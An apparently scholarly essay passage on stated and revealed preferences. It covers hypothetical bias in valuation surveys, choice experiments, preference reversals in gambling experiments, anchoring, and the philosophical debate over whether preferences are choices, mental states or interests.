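Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined the results of experiments on this bias and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, with a few very large ratios pulling the mean higher. According to Carson, many such experiments use students and repeatedly tell one group that their answers will have no effect. The 1.35 ratio therefore mostly measures how people respond when their answers have no effect, and Carson doubts that it applies to a survey that people expect the government to use. It may still apply to respondents who don't believe anyone in government will read the results.

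For goods that people use, economists can also compare survey answers with values inferred from behaviour. They can infer what a fishing site is worth from how far people travel to it, since those who live further away pay more per visit and visit less often, and the value of clean air from how much more people pay for similar houses where the air is cleaner. In 1996, Carson and colleagues collected 616 comparisons between such estimates and contingent valuation surveys, from 83 studies. On average, the survey value was 0.89 times the value inferred from behaviour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.96. The median ratio was 0.75, and the correlation between the two kinds of estimate was 0.78.

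These figures don't contradict the 1.35, because here neither side of the comparison is an actual payment for the good itself. To infer a value from travel, an economist must decide, for example, what an hour of driving costs the driver. A ratio below one may therefore mean that the survey value was too low or that the inferred value was too high. Carson also reports a clear publication bias. Published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, which suggests that some researchers picked results that supported their side. Like the 1996 average, later reviews of particular kinds of good found that surveys gave lower values than behaviour did. This was true for outdoor recreation and for small reductions in the risk of death, where the comparison is with the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs.

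Referendums are closer to the surveys that Arrow and colleagues had in mind, because voters know that they will have to pay if the measure passes. In some American studies, researchers asked people a question worded almost the same as a real ballot measure. The surveys predicted the votes well, and slightly underestimated support when researchers counted "don't know" as no. The measures often involve passive use as well as direct use, so these studies are probably the best evidence for the method, but there are few of them. If hardly anyone visits a coast or votes on it, researchers have no behaviour to compare with the answers. Anyone who accepts the $3 billion figure has to assume that people answer questions about such a coast as accurately as they answer questions about fishing sites and ballot measures.

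### Choice experiments

A contingent valuation survey puts a price on a whole plan, such as a new railway. Researchers use discrete choice experiments to estimate what each feature is worth, such as a shorter journey or a lower fare. In these experiments, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features. The method grew out of market research, and environmental economists began to use it in the late 1980s.

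Choice Modelling Academy's *Revealed and stated preference data* gives the example of a traveller from Sydney to Melbourne who can take a two-hour flight for $200 or a four-hour high-speed train for $150. If she chooses the train and has no other reason to prefer it, saving $50 is worth more to her than saving two hours, so she values an hour at less than $25. No purchase could show this if the railway does not exist. Even where it does, fast services usually cost more than slow ones. If time and price always change together, an analyst cannot tell from ticket sales how much each matters to travellers, but an experimenter can vary them separately.

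She begins by choosing the features and the levels each can take, such as journeys of two, three or four hours. Four features at three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 possible journeys, too many to show to one person, so she uses an experimental design, a smaller set that still separates the effects of the features. Nine journeys are enough if each level of any feature appears exactly once with each level of every other feature. This assumes that the features don't interact. If an extra hour is much worse on a crowded train than on an empty one, the nine journeys will give misleading estimates, and the results won't reveal the error.

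She then puts the journeys into pairs or larger sets and asks people to choose one from each. She usually estimates the money value of each feature with the conditional logit model that McFadden used for BART. The payment vehicle matters here too, because a price that people don't expect to pay will have too little influence on their choices.

Offering more than two options can weaken people's incentive to tell the truth. Suppose a council will build whichever of three parks gets the most support. A woman who likes park A best may choose park B if she wants to stop C and thinks A has no chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that neither choice experiments nor contingent valuation is better in general.

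### Combining surveys with market data

Market data come from choices with real consequences, while survey data can cover options that don't exist and features that always change together in the market. Researchers can fit one logit model to both datasets, but they have to allow for different amounts of noise, because less noise means a larger scale parameter and so larger estimated weights on the options' features.

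Suppose a survey of commuters gives a weight of −0.06 for each extra minute of travel and −0.30 for each extra dollar. Here are two possible results from the tickets that commuters buy:

| Data | Per minute | Per dollar | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −0.06 | −0.30 | $12 |
| Market, case A | −0.03 | −0.15 | $12 |
| Market, case B | −0.03 | −0.10 | $18 |

In case A, the survey weights on time and money are twice the market weights, but a minute is worth 0.06/0.30 = 0.20 dollars in the survey and 0.03/0.15 = 0.20 dollars in the market, or $12 an hour in both. The same preferences fit both datasets if the market choices contain twice as much noise, so the larger survey weights need not mean that people care more about time and money when they answer questions. The extra noise is plausible because the analyst cannot see everything that affects a real journey.

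The difference in noise still matters for forecasting. Consider a train that is 20 minutes faster than the bus and costs a dollar more. With the survey weights, its advantage is 20 × 0.06 − 0.30 = 0.90, and the logistic formula predicts that 71% of commuters will take it. With the market weights of case A, the advantage is 0.45 and the prediction is 61%. To forecast ticket sales, a planner should therefore take the relative weights from the survey and the scale from the market data.

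In case B, the survey weight is twice the market weight for time but three times the market weight for money. No single change of scale can account for both ratios, so the disagreement is real. An hour is worth $18 in the market and $12 in the survey. A train that saves ten minutes and costs $2.50 more charges $15 for each hour saved. The survey weights predict that 46% of commuters will choose it, while the market weights predict 51%. Extra noise can't explain this difference, because it pulls a share toward 50% but not past it.

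For the joint estimation, researchers set the market's scale parameter to 1 and estimate a weight for time, a weight for money and the survey's scale parameter. In case A they would get −0.03, −0.15 and 2. They then fit the two datasets separately and check whether the shared weights fit significantly worse. The test requires at least two features that appear in both datasets. If price were the only shared feature, a change of scale could explain any difference between its weights.

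A failed test does not show which dataset is wrong. Commuters may give less weight to a delay in a questionnaire than when waiting on a platform, which would make the survey's value of time too low. Or the market weights may be wrong because the faster trains are also more comfortable, and some of what people seem to pay for speed is for comfort. Passing the test is not conclusive either, since the same mistake could affect both datasets.

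### Current guidance

By 2011 researchers had done at least 7,500 stated preference studies, and many people still judged them by the NOAA panel's rules for court cases about oil spills. Johnston and colleagues set out to replace those rules with guidance for a wider range of uses, including health. They kept the panel's advice to present a question about an environmental programme as an advisory referendum. They noted that researchers had never widely followed its advice to interview people in person, which predates internet surveys. They also noted that the panel had not considered choice experiments.

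Their recommendations give more weight to incentives. They criticise earlier guides for allowing open questions about the most a person would pay, and for implying that a yes-or-no question is incentive compatible regardless of the good or the method of payment. Researchers should tell respondents who would pay, how, how often and for how long, and payment must be compulsory for a truthful answer to be the respondent's best choice. They should also describe present conditions, the proposed change and what would bring it about, then check that people understood and believed the description. Most studies need at least four to six focus groups with members of the target population beforehand, and a pilot survey where possible.

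MARBEFES (2026), a guide from a European marine research project, still cites Johnston and colleagues' guidance on what to consider when designing a survey.

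## Evidence that the question shapes the answer, since 1964

Contingent valuation surveys rely on respondents having a value to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, presented evidence that on many political questions most people answer without having a view.

### Answers without attitudes

Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that 90% of congressmen would have stayed on the same side.

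Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third, four years later, as well as their answers in the second did. This pattern does not fit gradual changes of opinion, which should move answers further in four years than in two. In the simplest model of drift, a correlation of 0.4 between answers two years apart implies a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between answers four years apart.

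He could think of only one plausible explanation. Some people hold a fixed view, and everyone else answers at random. If k is the share with a fixed view, two answers from the same person agree with probability

k + (1 − k)/2

however many years separate them. For thirteen in twenty, k is 0.3. The model also makes a sharp prediction. Anyone who switches sides between the first two interviews must be answering at random, so these people should split evenly in the third.

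Converse tested the model on a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He chose it because few people had thought about the issue and nothing in the news was likely to change the minds of those who had. The fit was "virtually perfect", and he put the share of the electorate with a real opinion below 20%. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. Survey researchers call the random answers non-attitudes.

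The same correlations have another explanation. Suppose everyone has a fixed attitude, but a vague question picks it up with random error. The correlation between two answers is then

variance of attitudes / (variance of attitudes + variance of errors)

which is also the same after four years as after two. This is close to Thurstone's picture of a judge whose responses fluctuate around a fixed scale value. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued for it in 1975 and blamed the questions more than the public.

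Converse had anticipated the objection. He looked at people who had brought up a subject, such as race, without prompting, and found that their answers on it were almost as stable as party loyalties, which were far more stable than views on policy. So people who care about an issue can answer the questions consistently. The others may still have attitudes, because people would also report a weak or rarely considered attitude with more error. A random utility model cannot settle whether they do, because it would assign equal utility to both answers for people who answer as if tossing a coin and for people who had thought hard and were indifferent.

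### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Random answers are at least compatible with a fixed preference plus noise. Psychologists soon found answers that contradicted each other in a predictable direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
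- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The P bet is worth $3.95 on average and the $ bet $3.94. Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately. Someone who prefers the P bet should give it the higher price. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected many people to choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, because their earlier work suggested that people attend mostly to the odds when they choose and to the prize when they set a price.

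In the first two of their three experiments, participants only imagined playing the bets. In the third, 14 men played them on a roulette wheel for up to $8 and stated their selling prices under the random-price procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak.

| | Selling price, imaginary | Buying price, imaginary | Selling price, real play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
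| Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Share of P choices reversed | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Share of $ choices reversed | 6% | 27% | 11% |

Buying prices produced fewer of the predicted reversals than selling prices did, probably because people asked far too much when selling the $ bets. Selling prices for these bets averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while buying prices in the second experiment averaged 4 cents below it.

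Could people simply have been careless? Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness alone would produce. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, and suppose she misreports her preference with one probability when choosing and another when pricing. Call the shares in the four possible cells a (P bet both times), b (chose P, priced $ higher), c (chose $, priced P higher) and d ($ bet both times). Then, whatever the two error rates,

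p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The right-hand side is about 0.29 for the first experiment and is also above 0.25 for the other two, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. The model comes closest at p = ½, where it predicts that both kinds of reversal will be equally common. In the first experiment, one kind was nearly fourteen times as common as the other.

The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, gives more direct evidence that people use different information when choosing between bets than when pricing them. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the P bet did. The size of the loss had no such effect on prices. The relative size of the two prizes affected prices but not choices.

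Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards. A P bet needs only a small adjustment, but a $ bet needs a large one, and people don't adjust enough. One participant defended his price by saying it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was 7 in 36.

After the real-money experiment, the researchers tried to talk eleven of the men out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter described a money pump, in which he sells them the $ bet at the high price they had set, swaps it for the P bet they say they prefer, and buys that back at the low price they had set for it. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. Most of the men therefore treated the conflict as a mistake once they saw it, as Savage did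 with Allais's gambles.

### Two economists try to remove the effect

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They compared people who played for real money with people who did not, and let participants say they were indifferent. They paid out on one randomly selected decision, so winnings on one bet could not affect how people treated the next.

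The reversals persisted with real money at stake, and by the usual measure they became more common. That measure is the share of P-bet choices that people go on to contradict. It can rise because fewer people choose the P bet, so the increase is weak evidence that money makes anyone less consistent. But this experiment makes it hard to argue that reversals occur only because nothing is at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

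### Intransitive choices or mismatched prices

A reversal might mean that a person's preferences are circular. She might prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to $5 in cash, and $5 to the P bet. In that case, her prices match her preferences, but her preferences are intransitive. Economists also proposed that someone whose preferences are transitive but violate the independence axiom might state misleading prices when experimenters use the random-price procedure or pay out on only one randomly selected decision.

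Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They used prices only to rank the bets. When a participant's prices decided which bet in a pair she played for money, she played the one she had priced higher, so she had no reason to overstate or understate them. They also asked her to choose between each bet and a sum of cash fixed in advance.

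Suppose she chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $7, and the cash sum is $5. According to her prices, she should take the $5 over the P bet and the $ bet over the $5. Her actual choices show where the conflict arises:

| $ bet or $5? | P bet or $5? | Diagnosis | Approximate share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ bet | $5 | Choices run in a circle | 10% |
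| $5 | $5 | $ bet priced too high | 66% |
| $ bet | P bet | P bet priced too low | 6% |
| $5 | P bet | Both prices wrong | 18% |

Only about one reversal in ten came from intransitive choices, while more than four in five involved overpricing the $ bet. Tversky and colleagues conclude that the reversals violate procedure invariance, the assumption that different ways of eliciting a preference yield the same ranking. They suggest that people give more weight to a feature measured in the same units as the answer, so the dollar prize counts for more when people set a price in dollars than when they choose. If so, people should also choose a smaller payment soon over a larger one later and yet put a higher price on the later one. They found this reversal too, and an unusual attitude to risk cannot explain it because those payments involve no gamble.

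This diagnosis is a bigger problem for measuring preferences than intransitivity would have been. Each procedure can produce a reasonably orderly ranking, but the rankings disagree, whereas intransitive choices would fit no ranking.

### Preferences made while answering

Slovic argued in the 1990s that in such cases people construct a preference during the task, based on whatever the question makes prominent. Asking people to price a bet draws their attention to the prize, while asking them to choose between two bets encourages them to compare the odds. An experimenter who knows the procedure can therefore predict which way a constructed preference will lean, unlike the random answers Converse described.

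The theory has limits, since nobody has to construct a preference for $10 over $5. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, report that most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences mainly when they are new to the kind of choice they face.

Familiar goods are therefore a harder test for the theory. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether she would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then asked for the most she would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, and the method used for the second question was incentive compatible.

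Those digits have nothing to do with a keyboard, yet the fifth of students with the lowest numbers would pay $16 for it on average, compared with $56 for the fifth with the highest. For every product, students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest. Each fifth contained only eleven students, so their averages are rough, but the correlation was statistically significant for all six products.

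The students nevertheless agreed on the order of similar goods. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a student starts with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If she happens to agree to $25, she remembers it and is then willing to pay more than $25 for the better bottle. An arbitrary first answer thus leads to an orderly series of later ones. A shopper who remembers her earlier choices and tries to be consistent with them could therefore pass the tests that Afriat and Varian devised, including GARP, even if her first purchase had been an accident.

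A buyer might rely on a suggested price because she doesn't know what a good is worth. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues played 132 participants an unpleasant noise, which has no market price, and had them state how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Before participants stated an amount, the researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Over nine rounds with real payments, the first group wanted 40 cents on average and the second 60 cents. A third group, who saw no suggested price, wanted 44 cents. All three groups heard the same noise and saw the same range of possible payments. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, argues that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience they have sampled is good or bad.

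Later attempts to repeat this work mostly found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random numbers had very little influence on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect than the original. The threefold gap in the price of a keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how arbitrary valuations usually are, and preference reversals are much better established than this effect.

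### Whether practice reveals a preference

Plott, who had tried to make the reversals disappear in 1979, proposed a different interpretation in 1996. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real stakes to find out what they are. He argued that their early answers are impulsive, so experiments that stop there record choices made before people have learned their preferences.

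Some of the evidence supports him. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, varied incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them, and reduced the incidence of reversals. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals run about equally in both directions, as they would if people were careless. In a repeated auction, selling prices also tend to conflict with people's choices by smaller sums in the last round than in the first.

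However, answers can become stable without reflecting a preference that existed beforehand. Ariely and colleagues argue that a person's valuations become stable around an arbitrary starting point. Bidders in a repeated auction may also be learning what others bid. To distinguish discovery from construction, we need to know whether people who start from different numbers end up with the same valuation. Ariely and colleagues report that experience did not reduce the influence of the first number in their noise experiments. This kind of evidence can help distinguish the two, whereas a falling rate of reversals cannot, but the result is not decisive because later work found weaker effects.

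Plott's hypothesis is most plausible for choices that people make often and whose results they notice, such as what to have for lunch. Few people get such practice at valuing a remote coast or choosing a pension.

### One utility behind both answers

In the real-money experiments, choosing a bet and selling one implied different preferences, even though both are things people do. The contrast that economists who distrusted surveys drew between what people say and what they do therefore doesn't explain the difference. An economist who defines preference by choice has to decide which of the two choices to use.

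Adjusting for differences in noise, as researchers do when they combine surveys with market data, cannot reconcile this disagreement with a single latent utility. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's small real-money experiment, the men chose the P bet 57% of the time but priced it higher only 30% of the time. A change in noise alone could not move a share from one side of 50% to the other.

Collins and James (2015) account for reversals better with a richer model, which combines random choice with the effect of the response mode (whether people choose or set a price). An analyst can therefore keep one utility function and add a term for the extra weight that people give to the prize when they set a price. But she could equally take the prices as accurate and add a term for the extra weight that people give to the odds when they choose. People price the $ bet too high relative to their choices, as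 Tversky and colleagues say, but they also choose it too seldom relative to their prices. More choices and prices of the same kind would not show which standard is right, so anyone who says that either choices or prices reveal a person's real utility needs a separate reason for trusting them.

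## Whether preferences are choices, mental states or interests, since 1973

Some people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and their behaviour alone could not show economists which ranking to trust. An economist who says that someone prefers one option to another might mean only that the person's choices follow a certain pattern, that the person is in a mental state that leads to those choices, or that the option would serve the person's interests better. Philosophers and economists have argued over these meanings since the 1970s, mostly while debating revealed preference theory.

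### Three theories with one name

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes three things called revealed preference theory. One is the research programme from Samuelson to Afriat and beyond, which produced tools for fitting a utility function to recorded choices and using it to predict further ones. Beck does not object to these tools. Another is the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence.

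The third, and most disputed, is the claim that a preference is only a pattern of choice. On this view, an economist who says that someone prefers red wine to white means only that the person would choose red when both are available. Philosophers call this view behaviourism about preference. They call the opposing view mentalism, which holds that preferences are real mental states. This behaviourism covers only the technical term in economics, so a behaviourist can still say in ordinary conversation that she prefers red wine and be describing how she feels about it.

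An economist can accept only choices as evidence of preferences without believing that preferences are choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare economists with archaeologists, who dig up pots and pans to learn about the people who used them. Economists could likewise treat choices as evidence of mental states, as the word "revealed" suggests. A behaviourist could also use evidence other than choices, since a survey answer might help to predict a pattern of choice even if the preference consists only of that pattern.

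### Sen's dinner guest

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in a 1973 lecture that economists found the axioms of revealed preference plausible only because they thought of choices as revealing an underlying preference. Without such a preference, it is unclear why a person's choices should be consistent.

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen added that people sometimes choose what they do not expect to benefit from. He told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy takes the large apple, which annoys the second. The second boy says he would have taken the small one, so the first asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he has. If the second boy would have taken the small apple because his friend's pleasure pleased him, a motive Sen called sympathy, he has lost nothing. But if he would have taken it only because he thought it was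 the right thing to do, a motive Sen called commitment, he has a reason to be annoyed. Sen argued that because of commitment, what a person chooses can differ from what makes them better off.

In 1993, Sen used another example to challenge the idea that consistency can be judged from choices alone. A dinner guest would like the last apple in the basket but takes nothing, because taking the last one is rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. She is not being irrational, but no single ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" could produce both choices.

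A behaviourist can restore consistency by describing the options in more detail. Taking the last apple is then a different option from taking an apple when another remains, so the guest can rank taking nothing above the first and below the second. But if any difference between two situations can make the options different, no choices will conflict. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and Sen thought this requires knowing something about the guest's aims or values.

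Dietrich and List use a variant in which the guest takes the medium apple when there are three sizes and the small one when the large one is gone. She might be following a rule of politeness, or she might want her hosts to think well of her. Both explanations fit her choices, but her honest account of them would depend on which was correct, and she might also act differently if nobody were watching. Dietrich and List conclude that there can be a fact about which explanation is correct even when the choices observed so far do not settle it.

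### Economics without psychology

By the early 2000s, some economists were using psychological experiments and brain scans to criticise standard economic models. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that an economic model makes no claims about the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute it. As Dietrich and List summarise their position, only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Gul and Pesendorfer also thought that a theory should ideally represent people as maximising something.

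Part of this argument is hard to dispute, since an economist forecasting petrol sales may not need to know about drivers' mental states. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, adds that people choose out of habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and that researchers have successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If consistent choices can come from so many sources, there is a case for modelling only the choices and not what produces them.

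However, this doesn't justify ignoring other evidence when it is available. Dietrich and List see no reason for economists to decide in advance what counts as evidence, since scientists regularly learn to observe things they once could not. Two theories that imply the same choices can also differ in their other implications.

Dietrich and List then argue for mentalism. The best theories of economic decisions contain rankings and probabilities that play the roles of preferences and beliefs. Scientists provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, as physicists did with the Higgs boson before they detected it. If economics is a normal science, economists should therefore accept that preferences and beliefs exist.

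A sceptic might accept that these rankings correspond to something real but doubt that it is a mental state. Dietrich and List reply that beliefs represent how things are, while preferences move a person towards one option rather than another, and that playing such a role is at least a sign of a mental state. Functionalists go further and hold that playing the role makes something a mental state. They therefore count whatever moves a person towards one option in this way as a preference, whether it is a deliberate judgement or a pattern of nerve signals. So functionalists can also largely treat the chooser as a black box, as Beck notes in reply to Thoma.

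An economist who treats her models only as tools for prediction will deny that a theory's success shows that what it describes exists. Dietrich and List themselves accept that if a person's choices are perfectly consistent, her ranking contains no information beyond the choices, and that whether the ranking is real is mainly a metaphysical question. Functionalism also makes mental preferences easy to have. Even a shopper who spends fixed shares of her money out of habit may count as having them, because the habit guides her purchases.

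### Choices and beliefs

Philosophers use cases of mistaken belief to argue that a preference cannot be a pattern of choice. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers from this that he prefers wasabi to an empty spoon will wrongly expect him to eat it again. If preferences were patterns of choice, knowing what Sam chose would be enough to know what he preferred, but we also have to know what he thought he was choosing.

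A behaviourist could reply that Sam's belief is one of the circumstances in which he chose. On this view, preferring avocado to wasabi means choosing avocado when one can tell them apart. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects this reply because it brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to avoid.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that economists must take account of a person's beliefs, but only when describing that person's options. The description must fit what the person believes about the option, and it must include any feature that would change the choice if the person believed it to be present rather than absent. On this account, Sam chose a spoonful of something that tasted of avocado. The description can leave out the spoon's material if he would have made the same choice with any other spoon. Thoma still treats preferences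 as patterns of choice, but among options as the person sees them.

Beck asks why some features matter and others do not. The obvious answer is that Sam cares about the taste and not the spoon, which is a fact about what motivates him. Beck argues that Thoma's proposal therefore uses information about preferences without calling it that.

This objection is less damaging than it looks. An experimenter could find out which features matter to Sam by changing the label on the jar, then the spoon, and watching what he does. She would learn that the label affects his choice, but not why. Beck is right that a mentalist would collect the same information, but that doesn't show it is about a mental cause. Thoma's concession, however, rules out the stricter position that choices are the only evidence economists need, because someone has to find out what Sam believes.

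### Whether a pattern can explain its parts

A woman orders falafel, and an economist explains that she prefers vegetarian food. If her preference is a mental state that led her to order the falafel, he has named a cause. But if it is only a pattern in what she orders, his explanation seems circular, because this order is part of the pattern.

Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. She favours the view that we explain things by showing that many of them fit a single pattern. In a 1949 passage that Thoma quotes, the economist I. M. D. Little similarly wrote that a map of England explains the terrain, although the map-maker used nothing but the terrain to draw it. Likewise, we understand the falafel order better once we know that it fits a years-long pattern of meatless meals.

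Such a pattern is useful as long as conditions stay much the same. If the restaurant starts serving meat grown in a laboratory without killing any animals, whether the woman orders it will depend on whether she avoids meat to spare animals or to control her cholesterol. Her past orders may fit both reasons equally well.

In a later article, *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2024) argues that preferences understood as behaviour can sometimes provide causal explanations. They can do so when many different underlying processes could produce the same behaviour. If drivers who think in very different ways all buy less petrol when the price rises, the details of how any one of them thinks add little to the explanation. She argues that such preferences can also explain well when the surroundings are an important cause of what people do, or when we cannot separate a person's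 own preferences from the surroundings that produce the behaviour.

Some defenders appeal to a popular account of causation, on which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Beck tests this idea with a woman who chooses coffee over tea. Offered a choice between a coin toss that might win her a coffee and one that might win her a tea, she picks the coffee toss, as the independence axiom requires. To test whether her first choice caused the second, we would have to change the first and leave everything else alone, for instance by switching the cups as she reaches out, so that she takes the tea. Whatever made her want coffee would still be there, so she would still pick the coffee toss. Neither choice therefore causes the other, and both come from a common source.

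A behaviourist could answer that a proper change to the first choice must also change whatever underlies that choice. Beck says it is then hard to see how the behaviourist's position differs from functionalism.

Beck traces a more modest defence to Vredenburgh and the philosopher Christopher Clarke. On this view, a preference is a link between circumstances and choices. Saying that a person prefers to follow a social norm means that she follows it when she expects others to follow it too and to disapprove if she does not. Changing her expectations would change what she does, so the statement is causal even though it does not refer to a preference in her head.

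Beck responds with Guala's example of two neighbours who give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and he is sorry the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can say that Tony would give if his neighbours did and that Vince would not. But Tony's regret suggests this before anyone changes their behaviour, and a mentalist can easily explain why, because the regret and the readiness to give both come from his wanting the fair. A behaviourist might notice that people who express regret often contribute later, but she has no comparable explanation. This seems to be Beck's strongest argument. It shows that behaviourists lack an account of why data other than choices should be informative, though not that they make worse predictions from a given set of data.

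### How detailed preferences have to be

The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as mental states, which he calls total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options and subjective because they depend on how the person sees those options. They are total because they reflect everything she thinks relevant, including her moral commitments and manners.

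On this account, the guest who leaves the last apple does what she prefers, all things considered. Sen would say that politeness kept her from taking what she wanted. Hausman counts the politeness as part of her preference. This keeps the economic theory simple, because only preferences, beliefs and constraints then determine what people choose. But her preference no longer shows which option would benefit her.

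Thoma doubts that people have enough evaluations of this kind. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers its taste to that of tea, and drinks tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her flatmate can explain both choices with a few simple attitudes like these. A model that assigns her a consistent ranking needs more elaborate options, such as "coffee on a day with an important meeting". It may also need to include whether she is in a hurry, the milk is running out or she wants to impress a tea drinker.

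With six such features, each either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible mornings and 128 combinations of a morning and a drink. A complete ranking would have to cover 8,128 pairs. Thoma sees no reason to think that people form attitudes to such detailed options, even when they choose deliberately and for good reasons. Someone can weigh her liking for coffee against her nerves and pick up the tea without forming any further judgement about tea on mornings like this one. Thoma therefore reads the rankings in decision theory as descriptions of choice, and looks for the mental causes of choice among simpler attitudes.

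Beck replies that a preference does not have to be a conscious judgement. It could be the whole mechanism that makes Thoma choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even though part of that mechanism is idle on quiet days. He also argues that the mentalist reading adds information. If we have watched her only on quiet days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea correctly summarises the choices we have seen. But it is false as a description of what produces those choices, because it leaves out the part of the mechanism that responds to meetings.

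The second argument needs a qualification, because many behaviourists define preferences by what a person would choose as well as by what she has chosen. They would also reject the simple function, since she would choose tea before a meeting. Beck's first argument meets Thoma's objection, but if "preference" means everything in a person that leads to a choice, we learn little about a single choice from being told that it came from her preference. Beck accepts this and says that economic explanations work better for large sets of choices, where a utility function rules out many possible mechanisms.

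Hausman responds that the theory is an idealisation, so an economist can ignore sore throats and milk shortages if they don't affect the choices she wants to explain. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, agrees that this is often reasonable, but sees no guarantee that the level of detail that best fits a person's choices is also the level at which that person's attitudes explain them. She thinks that in most cases the best explanation will mention partial attitudes to particular aspects of the options.

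Thoma does not deny that mental states cause choices, but she denies that those states usually include an overall ranking of the options. She and her critics therefore disagree about less than the word "behaviourism" suggests. If she is right, a researcher who looks for a mental preference behind someone's choices may find several separate likes and dislikes, as a psychologist might with a smoker who wants to quit.

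### Preferences and interests

Economists usually judge policies by how far they satisfy people's preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer defended a minimal version of this practice, in which economists ask only whether a change would give some people more of what they would choose without giving others less. But Sam gained nothing from the wasabi he chose. Some of a person's preferences may also have little to do with her own life. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man who would prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, though he cannot choose whether one does.

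The economist John Harsanyi dealt with mistakes by distinguishing manifest preferences from true ones. In a 1977 essay, he described manifest preferences as those shown in a person's behaviour, including any that result from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are idealised. They are the preferences the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi believed that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own wants, so he proposed to correct errors and leave tastes alone. When adding up everyone's welfare, however, he also excluded antisocial preferences such as envy and sadism, which is a moral judgement, not a correction of error.

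The definition causes trouble when information changes what a person wants. Someone with all the facts about a detective novel would know who committed the murder and might no longer want to read it, but that does not make the novel a bad choice for someone who doesn't know. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 1986 asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The informed reader could then recommend the novel. This solves the problem but makes idealised preferences even harder to observe.

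Beshears and colleagues use the term "normative preferences" for a person's actual interests, and "revealed preferences" for tastes that would explain her behaviour. They expect the two to differ most when people accept a default, when the options are complicated or unfamiliar, when a seller is trying to persuade them, and when the costs and benefits come at different times. Pension choices meet most of these conditions. Economists can use this list to identify choices that may not reflect people's interests, but not to determine what those interests are.

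### A rule for conflicting choices

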